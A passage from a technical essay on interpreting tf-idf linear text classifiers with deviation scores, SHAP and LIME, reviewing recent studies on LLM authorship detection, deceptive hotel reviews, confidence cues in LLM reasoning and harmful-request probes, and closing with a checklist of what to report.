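Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. With an L1 penalty, "hong" may have a weight of zero even though it is much more common in one class. "Pretty great" can have a negative weight even though it is more common in positive reviews. Retraining adds to the second claim by showing whether the phrase has predictive value that other terms can't provide.

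The third claim depends on which label we mean. We can show that a phrase causes the *predicted* label by editing it, but that is a version of the first claim. For sentiment, we could also test whether the phrase causes the true label by changing it and asking people to judge the new text. This test makes no sense for deception, because whether a review is deceptive depends on who wrote it and why, and deleting a word doesn't change that.

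*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers about drawing conclusions about data from explanations of a model. The mean absolute Shapley value measures how strongly the model relies on a feature, but researchers commonly read it as the feature's strength. Günther and colleagues likewise say that people often mistakenly treat interventional SHAP as evidence of statistical or causal relationships in the world.

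### Recent studies that read linear text models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognize which language model wrote a response. Logistic regression on tf-idf unigrams and bigrams was right 85.5% of the time for five chat services (chance is 20%) and 83.7% of the time for four instruction-tuned models (chance is 25%). They listed the ten phrases with the largest weights for each chat service, leaving out common words that the services share. ChatGPT's phrases include "certainly" and "such as", and Claude's include "according to" and "based on".

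Deviation scores would show which phrases determined how a particular response was classified, and their averages would distinguish habitual phrases from rare but telling ones. With five classes, the difference between two classes' scores, such as ChatGPT's minus Claude's, is easiest to read. The scores for "according" and "according to" should be added together first, since the attribution is split between them.

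The scores couldn't show whether a language model would be hard to recognize without its characteristic phrases. Sun and colleagues came closer to answering that by having another model paraphrase the responses and training new neural classifiers on the results. These classifiers still reached 91.4% accuracy on the chat services, so many other cues remained. The phrases come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may use different ones.

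Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, used 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels. They trained a logistic regression on tf-idf unigrams ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the reviews each time, and took the 25 most predictive words for each class. Sixteen words for genuine reviews and 14 for deceptive ones, including "Chicago", were in the top 25 all ten times. This is a mild form of the refitting check, because any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their reviews. Resampling with replacement is a stronger check because it leaves out about 37% of the documents each time.

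A deviation score would add the effect of the word's absence. "Chicago" is presumably common in reviews of Chicago hotels, so a review without it gets a push toward "genuine". Almost every review of a hotel in another city would get the same push. This may be part of the reason why the classifier caught only 60% of the deceptive reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, even though 84% of the reviews it flagged were deceptive. (Words that mark genuine Chicago reviews, such as "Michigan" and "river", are also missing there, which pushes the other way.)

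A score for "Chicago" can't explain why the word is predictive. Qu and colleagues suggest that fake reviews tend to name the hotel and city in full, and they support this by showing that city names are also among the strongest predictors in reviews from the other three cities. This pattern may partly reflect how researchers collected the data, since paid crowd workers wrote the fake reviews and travelers wrote the genuine ones. In a small lab study, highlighted words alone confused all eight participants, who came up with reasons that were often wrong.

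Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, used linear regression to predict a language model's confidence in its answer from the n-grams in its written reasoning. Their main analysis used n-gram counts scaled to unit length and an L1 penalty. When they replaced counts with tf-idf, the two phrase rankings were positively correlated for most models and phrase lengths, but their top 100 phrases overlapped less than their top 500.

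Part of that difference may come only from the units. If we multiply a column by its idf factor and divide its weight by that factor, every prediction and deviation score stays the same, but the ranking by weight changes. Comparing deviation scores would remove this effect and leave the real differences, which come from the penalty and the length scaling.

Averaged deviation scores would also move some rare phrases far down the list. For one model, the ten three-word phrases with the most negative weights include "scored points total" and "student taken subjects", which each occur only twice in the reasoning for 21,500 questions.

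The regression can't test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, so Ozaki and colleagues ran an experiment. They told seven models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in six models and stayed the same in the other, whereas banning random phrases widened it in all seven. This is decent evidence that the choice of phrases matters. However, telling the models to *use* the same five phrases also shrank the gap in five of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with the phrases simply causing overconfidence. Deviation scores couldn't resolve this, because they describe the regression and not the language model whose confidence it predicts.

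*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the text classifier as a baseline for linear probes, which are classifiers that use a language model's internal activations, here to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos compares them by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. On XSTest, 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, the best tf-idf classifier scored 0.728 and the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the best tf-idf classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840.

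The best baseline uses runs of three to five characters, so its AUC doesn't show what it learned. Adding up the deviation scores by word could show whether it relies on the targets of the requests, such as "person" and "process", or on incidental phrasing. The refitting check would be very important because there are only 450 prompts.

The scores couldn't show whether the probe relies on the same cues, since two classifiers can rank prompts equally well using different ones. Each product in the probe's weighted sum is also a deviation score, because Tsatsos subtracts each activation's training mean and divides by its standard deviation before applying the weight. But the features are thousands of unnamed activations, so a ranked list of them would mean little to a reader.

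### Do explanation methods agree?

Another common check is whether a second method gives the same top words. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind for text classification. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, texts averaging 20 tokens from a sentiment data set, and a collection of deceptive reviews (*Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*).

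They found that different approaches can pick out very different words. The words picked out for neural networks tended to differ from those for traditional models such as support vector machines. LIME and SHAP gave more similar lists across models than the models' built-in measures did, which for a linear model are its weights.

Later work has found both agreement and disagreement. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) reports that a support vector machine, logistic regression and a random forest, all using tf-idf on Brazilian court documents, give similar importance to almost every word it compares. But it compares only words that were among the top features of all three models, which guarantees some of the agreement.

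*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* found large differences between methods even on simple models, where one would expect them to match. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derived formulas for a text classifier with a single attention layer and found that LIME's scores were quite different from gradient-based ones. Even "the LIME ranking" is ambiguous, since *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes several ways to produce one, including multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and using the order in which features enter the fitted model.

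For a linear classifier, the gradient, the deviation score and LIME's coefficients all come from the same weights, so we can usually work out why two of their lists differ. For the same reason, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

Comparing SHAP scores between models needs more care, because the scores may have been computed differently. In their film-review study, Shanto and colleagues multiplied tf-idf values by weights for the support vector machine, but for a transformer they masked parts of the text and ran the model again. They call both results SHAP values. A word could rank differently for the two models because the models differ, or just because one method scores tf-idf columns and the other scores pieces of text.

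### What to report

Günther and colleagues argue that whoever provides an explanation should state which conclusions it supports. Readers also need enough detail to reproduce deviation scores, but published descriptions often omit some of it. Zia and Malik, for example, give the n-gram range, class weights and random seed of their classifiers, but not the penalty or the background data.

Their results also show that software versions affect whether feature names are readable. With version 3.10.8 of the plotting library Matplotlib, SHAP's default plots garbled names in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. A popular workaround fixed this for every language except Urdu. But Matplotlib 3.11.0 draws text differently, and the workaround now garbles names that would otherwise be readable.

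A short list is enough. For the film-review classifier with bigrams, it might read:

- Output scale: log-odds
- Class: positive scores favor "positive review" (label 1)
- Background: mean of all 20,000 training reviews, with no sampling
- N-gram range: one and two words, lowercased, found in at least ten training reviews
- Scaling: scikit-learn's default tf-idf, then unit length
- Penalty: L2 with C = 0.1
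- Grouping: present terms listed separately, absent terms combined into one positive and one negative total
- Library versions: shap 0.52.0, plus the versions of scikit-learn and Matplotlib
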